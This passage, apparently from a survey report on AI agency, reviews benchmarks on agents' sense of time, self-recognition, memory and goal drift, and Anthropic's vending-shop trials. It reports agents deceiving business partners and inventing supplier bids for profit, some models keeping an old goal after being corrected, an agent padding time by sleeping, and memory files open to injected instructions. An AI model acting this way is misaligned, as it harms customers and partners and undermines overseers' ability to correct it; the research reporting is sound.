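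Current agents often fail at this last step. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock markets to published regulations. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool again. Each has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again, and the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict became the test. A model's score is the average of two rates: how often it called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they did not, so guessing would score 50%.

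Of 18 models, the best scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, even when people thought it pointless. Stating the length of the gap outright helped little. Cheng and colleagues found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts that the Qwen3 models wrote before acting. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages to judge how much time had passed.

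A general reminder to watch the time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially and most others very little. Training with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights to make a preferred response more likely than a rejected one, worked far better. After a single pass through the training cases, every trained model improved greatly on settings that the training had not included. Those models had at most eight billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. The test also depends on both a sense of elapsed time and knowledge of how fast the world changes, so a low score could come from a weakness in either.

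### Estimating its own working time

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds each of 68 short tasks would take them, then timed the work. The median estimate was about six times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. Both gave durations that would be reasonable for a person doing the tasks. The estimates of two small open models had no significant relation to the real times. Estimates made after the tasks, without a clock, were no better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8.

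Newer agents do better, though unevenly. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the Codex scaffold. Their 222 tasks range from exam questions to automated research. Every agent could read a clock by calling a tool. Before the work began, they asked each agent to forecast how long it would take. In separate runs, they told the agents to work for a set time, between about a minute and 60 hours. On 23 of the tasks, they also asked afterwards how long the work had taken.

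| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of forecasts | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Typical error afterwards, with all time cues removed | about 2.6 times | 5.4 times | about 2.6 times |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times more | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Average score on the tasks themselves | 54.6% | 55.6% | 61.9% |

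Most forecasts were too long, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take. All three models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. The forecasts rose roughly in step with the actual durations. Sol's were too long by a fairly steady factor of three, so a scaffold could correct them by dividing by three.

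Estimates made afterwards depended heavily on what was in the record. When Sol could see the session's timestamps and tool timings, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed those cues, the factor rose to 5.4. Short exam questions account for most of that rise, and with those questions excluded, the factor was 1.7.

How well a model works for a set time depends more on the model than on the scaffold. Except on open-ended work, Fable took about as long as the task needed, whatever time was requested. In one run with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from that point, and answered after 15 minutes. A model cannot take in new text while it is thinking, so a clock helps only if the model stops to read it. To test whether the scaffold caused the difference between models, the researchers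 ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. They scored how closely working time followed the requested time, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in proportion). Changing the model made a difference of about 0.7, and changing the scaffold about 0.15.

Fable's low figure may reflect habit more than inability, since most users want an agent to stop working on an exam question once the answer is ready. Astra's punctuality is also less impressive than it looks. In the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, Astra slept after the work appeared finished in 14 and went back over earlier work in another 74. All three agents scored higher with the longest time allowance than with the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks.

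The last row of the table matters most for the composition claim. Fable and Sol did the tasks about equally well, but Sol finished on time roughly ten times as often. Astra kept to a given time with a typical error of a factor of 1.18, but misjudged how long it would need by a factor of 2.9. Doing the work, keeping to a schedule and predicting how long the work will take are separate abilities in these agents, so "a sense of time" is itself more than one ability.

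### Waiting, checking again and stopping

Even if the scaffold timestamps every message, the agent will miss its three o'clock check on the parcel if no customer writes then, because nothing calls the model. Something outside the model has to call it, such as the reminder tool that Anthropic added in the second phase of its shop.

The agent could also stay awake and keep looking, which is expensive. *The Agent Board* (2026), a proposal for coordinating agents through a shared task board, sets out the arithmetic. Let T be the length of the wait and p the interval between checks, so that the agent makes n = T/p checks. If one call costs c, and each earlier check in the record adds h to the cost of a call, the total is

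nc + h × n(n + 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of n, because each check lengthens the text that all later calls must process. Over six hours, checking every half hour means 12 checks and a second term of 78h. Checking every five minutes means 72 checks and a second term of 2,628h, about 34 times as much. It also shortens the average delay in noticing the parcel from 15 minutes to two and a half. If the software watches for the event and calls the model only when it occurs, the amount of text the model processes no longer depends on the length of the wait.

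*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 monitoring tasks in imitation websites, such as applying for a job when a suitable one appears. One version of the agent had a tool that paused it for a chosen number of seconds. The other had a tool that watched the page and woke the agent when a stated condition seemed to hold. When tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56 with the pausing tool, at a median cost of $4.65 per task, and 69 with the watching tool, at $0.48. When the pausing agent succeeded, it reacted about 16 seconds faster at the median.

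In shorter runs of the same tasks, agents with the pausing tool often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. GPT-5.4 also sometimes stopped watching even though it had recognised that the event had not happened. Most of its failures in the longer runs were of this kind. But in the ten-minute version of tasks where the agent had to open messages or pages to find the news, GPT-5.4 succeeded less often with the watching tool (50%) than with the pausing tool (60%).

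Both developers and agents can make such repairs quickly. In *BOXBOX* (2026), where agents revise their own scaffolds, one revision let a tool keep checking a running command on its own for up to 180 seconds. Before that, the model had to be called for each check.

Even with a timer, the model has to judge what to do next. If the parcel is still on the van at three, the agent must choose between checking again in an hour, phoning the carrier and warning the customer. The right choice depends on how late vans usually run and how urgently the customer needs the goods.

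### Missing from the model or from its inputs?

Models' inputs lack clock readings and wake-up calls, but a programmer can add both in an afternoon. Garikaparthi argues that such additions are not enough because the limitation is architectural, and that models need either training with timing signals or new designs. But much of his evidence comes from models that had no timing information, and Sol's accurate estimates when it could see its timestamps show how much that information can help. His case is stronger for forecasts, which the newest agents still make poorly. To make a forecast, a model needs to know its own running speed, which depends on the hardware and the provider. A scaffold could supply a log of earlier runs, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave to future work whether knowing its speed would improve a model's estimates.

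Models differ in how well they use a clock reading. Timestamps did little to help most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and Fable and Astra behaved very differently with the same access to a clock. But ordinary training seems to improve this part of agency. One short round improved the small models, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect, but have not tested, that reinforcement learning that stresses instructions about duration can teach models to control how long they work.

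A forecaster therefore has little reason to add years to a timeline on the grounds that agents lack a sense of time. The evidence for long periods is thin, since only four of the 222 tasks in *AgentTime* involved requests of more than 8.3 hours, and the monitoring tasks lasted 40 minutes at most. Over several weeks, an agent also needs a lasting record of what it was waiting for, which depends on memory rather than a sense of time.

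## A stable identity and memory across sessions

Suppose the shop agent restarts on Thursday and finds a line in its notes: "Promised Maria a refund by Friday." The writer may have been the agent itself, another copy of the same model that served customers on Wednesday, or a customer who found a way to write to the file. The shop owes Maria money in the first two cases but may owe her nothing in the third.

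An agent's identity marks which past actions, commitments and permissions are its own. It also keeps the agent's behavior consistent across copies and restarts, so that Maria hears the same refund policy on Tuesday and Thursday. Neither function requires consciousness. People get much of this from having one body and one continuous memory, both of which a language-model agent lacks.

### Is there anything stable to build on?

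In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) set four conditions for an agent's identity. An observer must be able to tell the agent from its surroundings and from other agents. The agent must remain recognisably the same during a session and from one session to the next, and its actions must not contradict one another. They argue that language-model agents struggle to meet these conditions because of how the underlying models work. The models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one call to the next. They are stochastic, meaning they choose each token partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently. They are also sensitive to wording, so a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

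In their view, a notes file does not solve this problem, because "memory is just another form of context". The model may still contradict what it reads there. Notes also blur the boundaries between agents. If two agents run on the same model and share half their notes, it is unclear whether they are two agents or one.

Perrier and Bennett concede that how far these properties undermine identity is largely an empirical question. They also note that a corporation, which has no body either, keeps its identity through stable institutions such as the law. A shop could do something similar by giving its agent one account, signing every note and logging every permission with an expiry date. That would settle which promises bind the shop, even if someone replaced the model, but it would not make the model behave consistently.

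An opposing argument from 2026 is that training favours an increasingly detailed and robust self-model. Developers train models to satisfy people, so a model has to predict what users want and what they expect of the model itself. A model that acts over many steps also benefits from anticipating its own actions. Statelessness need not prevent this, because the self-model would be in the weights, and every call starts from the same weights. But its proponents concede that current models can still behave in many mutually inconsistent ways, given the right context.

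A small experiment gives mixed evidence on whether agents behave consistently. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a persistent memory, told them they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each three times for ten cycles. The agents either built projects, ran experiments on themselves or philosophised about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all three runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three. Grok 4 did something different each time, even though the setting that controls randomness was at zero. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead. Three runs per model are too few to establish a stable character, and a stable preference for projects would not help an agent recognise its own promises.

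### Recognising its own words

Chat software labels each message in the context as coming from the assistant (the model), the user or the system (standing instructions). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text under each label in 25 models with public weights. In 13 of them, the model's internal activity was distinctly different when the text had the assistant label. Seven of those 13 could also identify the message as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages under the assistant label and at most 0.07 for the others. None of the 12 models without the internal difference could identify their own messages.

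The researchers then edited the mark in six of the seven models. When they replaced it with the values for a user's message, the models almost entirely stopped claiming their own messages. The reverse edit made them claim users' messages, though how often they did so varied a good deal. Accuracy on simple arithmetic and on questions about a message's content remained at least 93% throughout.

This ability had no clear relation to the models' published scores on a graduate-level science test (a correlation of 0.07 across 16 models), which supports the composition claim. But the test of this ability concerns the assistant label, not true authorship, since the model need not have written the text under that label. Models do worse without labels. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports a "systematic failure in self-recognition", with most models below 90% accuracy at deciding whether a text was their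 own. However, a chat-trained version of Llama 3 recognised its own text across several tasks, while the version without that training did poorly, according to the review of earlier work in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025).

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may judge whether it wrote a text by comparing the text with what its internal activity shows it intended to write. A notes file preserves the words but not that activity. Scaffolds also often return old notes as tool results, which labels them as outside material. The restarted shop agent may therefore have to judge from the wording alone who made the promise to Maria, unless the scaffold records the author.

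### Six kinds of persistence

Even with its authorship settled, a promise to Maria is only one of the things that have to last. In a review of agent research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide persistence into six kinds:

- Interaction persistence keeps the state of a conversation from one turn to the next. When a customer writes "make it two", the agent still knows which drink she means.
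- Task persistence lets work pause and resume. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can take on a job, work on it in the background and continue it in a later session.
- Episodic memory stores observations and reflections from past encounters. In *Generative Agents*, an experiment with 25 characters in a simulated community, each character kept a record of what it had observed and used it to plan its days.
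- Skill persistence preserves procedures. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saved the programs it wrote in a library and reused them.
- Environmental persistence means that the world stays changed, or goes on changing, while the agent is not looking. The shop's refrigerator empties overnight even if nothing calls the model.
- Authority persistence keeps credentials or permissions in force after the original exchange. A scheduled agent may be able to modify a live system every night, long after anyone last approved it.

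An agent can have one kind of persistence without the others. The customer records that Anthropic added to its shop supplied episodic memory, while the forced price checks supplied something closer to skill persistence. The agent could not learn from either whether its permission to give discounts had lapsed. Zhu and Cai consider lasting permissions a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because the policy behind a permission may change while the permission stays in force. They call for expiry conditions, budget limits and ways to revoke access. They also find much better evidence that agents can complete bounded jobs than that agents can manage obligations over weeks or months.

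### How scaffolds supply memory

Most agent memory follows one pattern, which *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) sets out formally. In simplified notation:

output = f(W, situation + R(M, q))

Here W stands for the model's weights, M for the stored notes and q for a query. R retrieves the notes that match the query, and the plus sign means that the scaffold joins them to the description of the current situation. After the model acts, the system updates M. It does not change W. The common methods differ in what they store and how they retrieve it, and each fails in its own way:

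- Long context keeps the whole record in the prompt. This works until the window is full, but each call has to process the entire record, and last month's prices stay in view beside today's.
- Summaries condense the record when it grows too long. They drop details, and they can turn a guess into a fact.
- Retrieval saves short notes and fetches those that best match the present question. A relevant note in different words may never come up.
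- Memory files leave it to the model to decide what to write down and when to look it up, so it can fail at either. They also carry a security risk. If outside text can enter the notes automatically, a malicious instruction can affect later sessions, as Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, point out.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared these methods on six kinds of work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure names, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, the tables change their names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The researchers ran each system with and without its memory and calculated

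gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Five of the systems used the same model, GPT-5.4:

| Memory method | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved notes (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Automatic summaries (Codex) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad kept by the model | 7.8% | $14.30 |

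Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record had the highest gain, 25.4%, but the margin of error for the full record is about nine points either way, so the ranking of the top systems means little. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad (9.4%) than with the full record (6.2%). A common failure was keeping an early mistaken belief despite feedback that the answers were wrong. Each sequence had only tens of problems, which favours the full record, because the record of a longer task, such as running a shop for a month, would not fit in the context window.

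In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in condensed lessons. Their agents play text games with strange hidden rules, such as one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent failed once and then wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. A complete record would have preserved the evidence against the rule. With the model Kimi K3, complete records did at least as well on every measure as the methods that condensed experience, but with Claude Opus 5, two of the condensing methods scored higher.

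### Why notes differ from learning

Xu and colleagues compare stored notes to a diary. Someone who has written down a lesson benefits only if they open the diary at the right moment, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. An agent with a growing notes file still runs on the model it started with, so without the notes it is no better at the job than on its first day.

They also argue that notes can be an inefficient way to learn a general rule. Suppose the shop sells gift boxes of two products, and some unfamiliar rule determines which pairs will sell. With 50 products there are N = 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. The agent looks up the n pairs it has already tried and judges the others correctly at most 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

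n/N + (1 − n/N) × 0.6

To reach 90%, it has to store 919 pairs. With 100 products it has to store about 3,700, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of products. If a model learns the rule in its weights, the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is, and that number may grow much more slowly.

The result depends on the 60% ceiling. If the model can work out the rule from the examples in its context, or if the notes state the rule, the advantage of changing the weights may disappear. Xu and colleagues accept this and acknowledge that nobody has tested their proposal on frontier models with equal computing power.

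*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) instead counts changes to weights and changes to stored notes as two forms of continual learning, since both can make the whole system better at its work. For a shop owner, the distinction matters only in new situations that the notes do not cover.

Most deployed agents keep their weights fixed, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of repeated updates. New training can also damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, which research in 1989 showed in neural networks trained on one task after another. Notes are easier to inspect, correct and delete than knowledge stored in weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), notes that an agent built up with one model also helped agents that ran on another. Memory alone therefore cannot define an agent's identity, since two different models can start work with the same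 recorded past.

### How well agents learn from experience

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings involving a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. Tasks in the same setting shared features, so experience with one could help with the next. The researchers scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. On average, it succeeded 28.8% of the time with no learning and 37.0% when reinforcement learning updated its weights. With records of its past attempts in context, it succeeded 49.4% of the time, and with both, 51.6%. The researchers also tried updating the weights by having the model learn from a copy of itself that had extra information, but its average was then 27.1%, lower than with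 no learning.

Adding weight updates to the best form of context therefore gained only about two points, and the standard errors of the two scores were 1.0 and 1.3 points. The change in behaviour was clearer. Agents with records of past attempts spent less time exploring, but they skipped checks that the new task required. Reinforcement learning restored many of those checks. On one task, splitting an electricity bill among roommates, the agent read back its payment requests in 6% of attempts with context alone and 44% with training added, and its successes rose from 10 of 16 to all 16. In this system, context seems to have supplied knowledge of the setting, while training improved the agent's habits. This may differ in other systems, and Mirtaheri and colleagues cite another study in which weight updates worked better than context for following adversarial instructions.

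Larger models learn quickly from notes alone when the tasks are short. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Kimi K3 improved over repeated games by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale when it kept nothing between games, and by 16.9 when it kept complete records. Claude Opus 5.5, in a scaffold with files and tools, improved by 23.0, about as much as the top human players in *Learn2Play Bench* (21.6). Those players had a higher peak score (84.3 against 80.1), but Claude had a higher average. Each trial lasted only five or ten games.

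Professional work is harder. The *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 jobs, each a series of five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs, even with feedback and a second attempt. All the systems had fixed weights and relied on stored notes. A low score may reflect a missing skill rather than poor learning, because an agent that lacks the skill for the second assignment never reaches the other three.

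If developers begin to update weights during deployment, it will become harder to keep copies of a model consistent. All copies now start from the same weights. After a year of such updates, a copy used in a shop would differ from one used in a bank, and the results of safety tests on the original might no longer apply to either. Mirtaheri and colleagues confined the changes to a small set of added weights, which leaves the shared model intact and would let a developer remove what one copy had learned.

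## Keeping a goal over a long task

An agent can remember every promise it has made and still pursue the wrong goal. Anthropic instructed the shop agent in its prompt to make a profit. A scaffold normally includes such instructions in every call, so the agent would have had that instruction in its context when it gave away a tungsten cube.

### What keeping a goal involves

"Keeping a goal" can mean several different things:

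- Holding a goal from the prompt means acting on it as reliably in the fourth week as on the first day.
- Resisting pressure means sticking to the goal when customers, colleagues or news reports favour another one.
- Returning to the goal means resuming it after an interruption or a side task, such as a week spent raising cash for a second refrigerator.
- Forming goals unprompted means choosing something to pursue when nobody has asked for anything.

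An unsupervised shopkeeper needs to hold its goal, resist pressure and return to the goal after interruptions. The owner supplies its purpose, so it doesn't need to invent one, but it does have to set subgoals that serve that purpose, such as finding a cheaper supplier. Some models take up projects when they have no task, as the experiment with six idle agents showed, but this would not help them run a shop.

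A useful agent must also drop a goal when its owner changes it, so it has to distinguish an owner's new instruction from a customer's plea. An agent fails if it is too stubborn or too compliant.

### Measuring goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long run. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each stock suited only one of these goals, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. The drift score, which has a maximum of 1, compares each run with an undisturbed one. If the agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks when undisturbed and 60% in the test, its score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

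In one test, agents had the goal of either making a profit or cutting emissions. They traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving emails and news articles that favored the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions. Drift fell to a minimal level when the researchers added a reminder that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

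Surprisingly, with the plain profit prompt, the stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9, while the two weaker ones scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or the avoidance of harm. Some of this drift may therefore be a considerate reading of a vague instruction rather than a loss of the goal.

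Returning to a goal was harder. In another test, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks once the fund reached a certain value. Even with the emphatic prompt, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and longer profit phases made the drift worse. GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after a 16-quarter profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still directed its new investments correctly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept a few high-emission stocks. In general, agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

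### Why agents drift

One possible cause is that the instruction makes up less and less of the text the model takes in. If the instruction has s tokens and each step adds k more, its share of the context after n steps is

s / (s + nk)

The 64-quarter runs added about 1,400 tokens per quarter. At that rate, a 500-token instruction would shrink from about 26% of the context after one quarter to about 0.6% after 64. To test whether this dilution causes drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower than with the real record, so dilution alone explains little of the drift.

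Another possible cause is that the agent continues its own recent pattern. A language model predicts how a text continues, and after many quarters of buying oil stocks, another such purchase is a likely continuation. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences and left the user's messages in place. The more of these replies the record contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, and the models whose performance fell most tended to be those that had drifted most before. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive. The explanation does fit the difference between the two tests, because an agent that starts well under pressure alone can keep doing the same thing, while an agent that switches goals has to change what it has been doing.

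Summaries can also drop constraints. When a scaffold condenses a long record, it usually keeps the original prompt, but a rule the owner added in week two, such as "no more free samples", is lost unless the summary includes it. The stock-trading experiments let the record accumulate in the context window, so they do not test this.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading tests with five newer models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They scored the portfolio at each step:

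drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total money

A portfolio scores 0 if it is entirely in the right stocks, 0.5 if it is evenly split, and 1 if it is entirely in the wrong stocks, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to 0. With an emphatic prompt, all the newer models stayed at 0 through 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations, but the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

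The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, then had the new model trade for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved further from the goal. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed it.

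When the inherited record also included a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 reliably got back to zero within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, even though the prompt told them to use the whole budget, including current holdings. This matters outside the simulation because companies replace models in the middle of a job, as Anthropic did in its shop, and a better model working from its predecessor's notes may repeat the earlier model's mistakes.

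The researchers also tested whether agents would accept a correction. After 15 quarters, they changed the prompt to state the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. Claude usually switched when reasoning was enabled.

In another test, the prompt set one goal and a user's message immediately contradicted it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several other tests. Following the prompt over a user who contradicts it is therefore a partly separate ability from resisting gradual drift. This supports the composition claim and suggests that the single entry for goals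 in most lists of agency covers more than one ability.

The setting also affects how far drift carries over. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from a bad record. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for error than managing a portfolio. In both settings, the agent always chose between two clearly opposed goals, which is rare in real work.

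### Reading the goal from inside the model

An agent that fails to reach a goal may have stopped pursuing it, or it may still be pursuing it but misunderstand the situation. Testers can allow for weak abilities by measuring them separately, but they often can't tell from an agent's actions alone how it understood the situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's behaviour with information decoded from its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network.

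The agent, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, moved one square at a time through grids with walls towards a marked goal. It could see the whole grid as text. It chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide, but only 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

Keys had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these grids, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.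 If so, associations learned in training can interfere with following the prompt from the first step, before any drift.

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to guess from the model's activations what each square contained. The probe was right for about 70% of squares, and its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off. The researchers used the probe's guesses to build a map and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

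A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before the model had reasoned about the problem and in 66.5% afterwards. It got all of the first five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing, and its accuracy on these was highest before the reasoning. After reasoning, the activations seem to contain more information about the next move and less about the route as a whole.

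Some of the match with the decoded map may be due to chance. The match was closest on grids with few walls (88.4%), where several moves are often equally good, and weakest in mazes (37.4%). The probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. When the researchers edited the activations to move the agent or the goal on the decoded map, edits to a single layer had no effect. Only edits to all layers at once changed the agent's moves.

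The study covers one small model on a short task, but its method addresses whether an agent put another goal first or lacked information, which can't be determined from the shop's accounts. When the agent sold metal cubes below cost, it may have put pleasing customers ahead of profit, or it may not have known what the cubes cost. Anthropic later showed it the purchase price of each item, which would help only in the second case.

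### The shopkeeping record

Andon Labs also tests agents in simulated shops. Backlund and Petersson published its original simulation, Vending-Bench, in early 2025. According to Menon and colleagues, it showed that even capable models could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Anthropic and Andon Labs opened the real shop to see whether such results carried over to the physical world. The agent seldom seemed to forget that it was supposed to make a profit, but it gave in to almost anyone who asked for a better price. It dropped its plan to abolish discount codes even though it had agreed with an employee that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff.

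In the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets, and the shopkeeper needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shopkeeper gave away half as many items. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money despite the manager. A third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate.

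The agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee mentioned a 1958 law that bans such deals. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. According to the news site Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

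Simulations make it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor to the original simulation. In the new version, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the final balance, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500 and produces 60 to 100 million tokens, while the scaffold trims the context to 69,000 tokens. The agent can therefore see only about a thousandth of its output at any time, and has to rely on notes and reminders for the rest.

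| Date | Model | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Office shop | Lost money |
| Second half of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Office shops in three cities | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Vending-Bench 2 | Beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Vending-Bench 2 | Did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 |
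| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Vending-Bench 2 | $11,182 |

The Opus 5 result is about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. The $63,000 did not come from a person playing. The balance also depends on negotiating, pricing and planning, so a higher score does not by itself show that an agent keeps its goal better.

Some of the methods behind these scores are troubling. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article says the $11,182 came from a competition between agents, but the Japanese site TechFeed says it came from the single-agent version. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the competition with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200.

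Andon Labs had seen similar conduct before. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used deception to make money, while Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), also from Andon Labs, calls the next model a step back towards the earlier behaviour. The first shopkeeper let customers persuade it to give up its profits, while several of these later models pursued profit at the expense of customers and business partners. They kept to the goal in their prompt but broke rules of fair dealing that most owners would take for granted.

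### Is persistence the easy part?

Some people who follow language models closely think persistence is the easy part of agency. A few lines of code can call the model again whenever it stops and tell it to keep going, and a little prompting will get it to try new ideas. They think the scarce ability is discernment, which means judging whether an approach is working and which of several efforts deserves more time. Without it, a persistent agent may try one hopeless approach after another.

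The shop's second phase offers some support for this view. Anthropic thinks the manager, which pressed the shopkeeper to keep selling, may have done more harm than good, whereas the required checks of prices and delivery times helped. The manager added little discernment because it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence". They kept going easily, but nothing made them notice that the conversation had stopped being useful.

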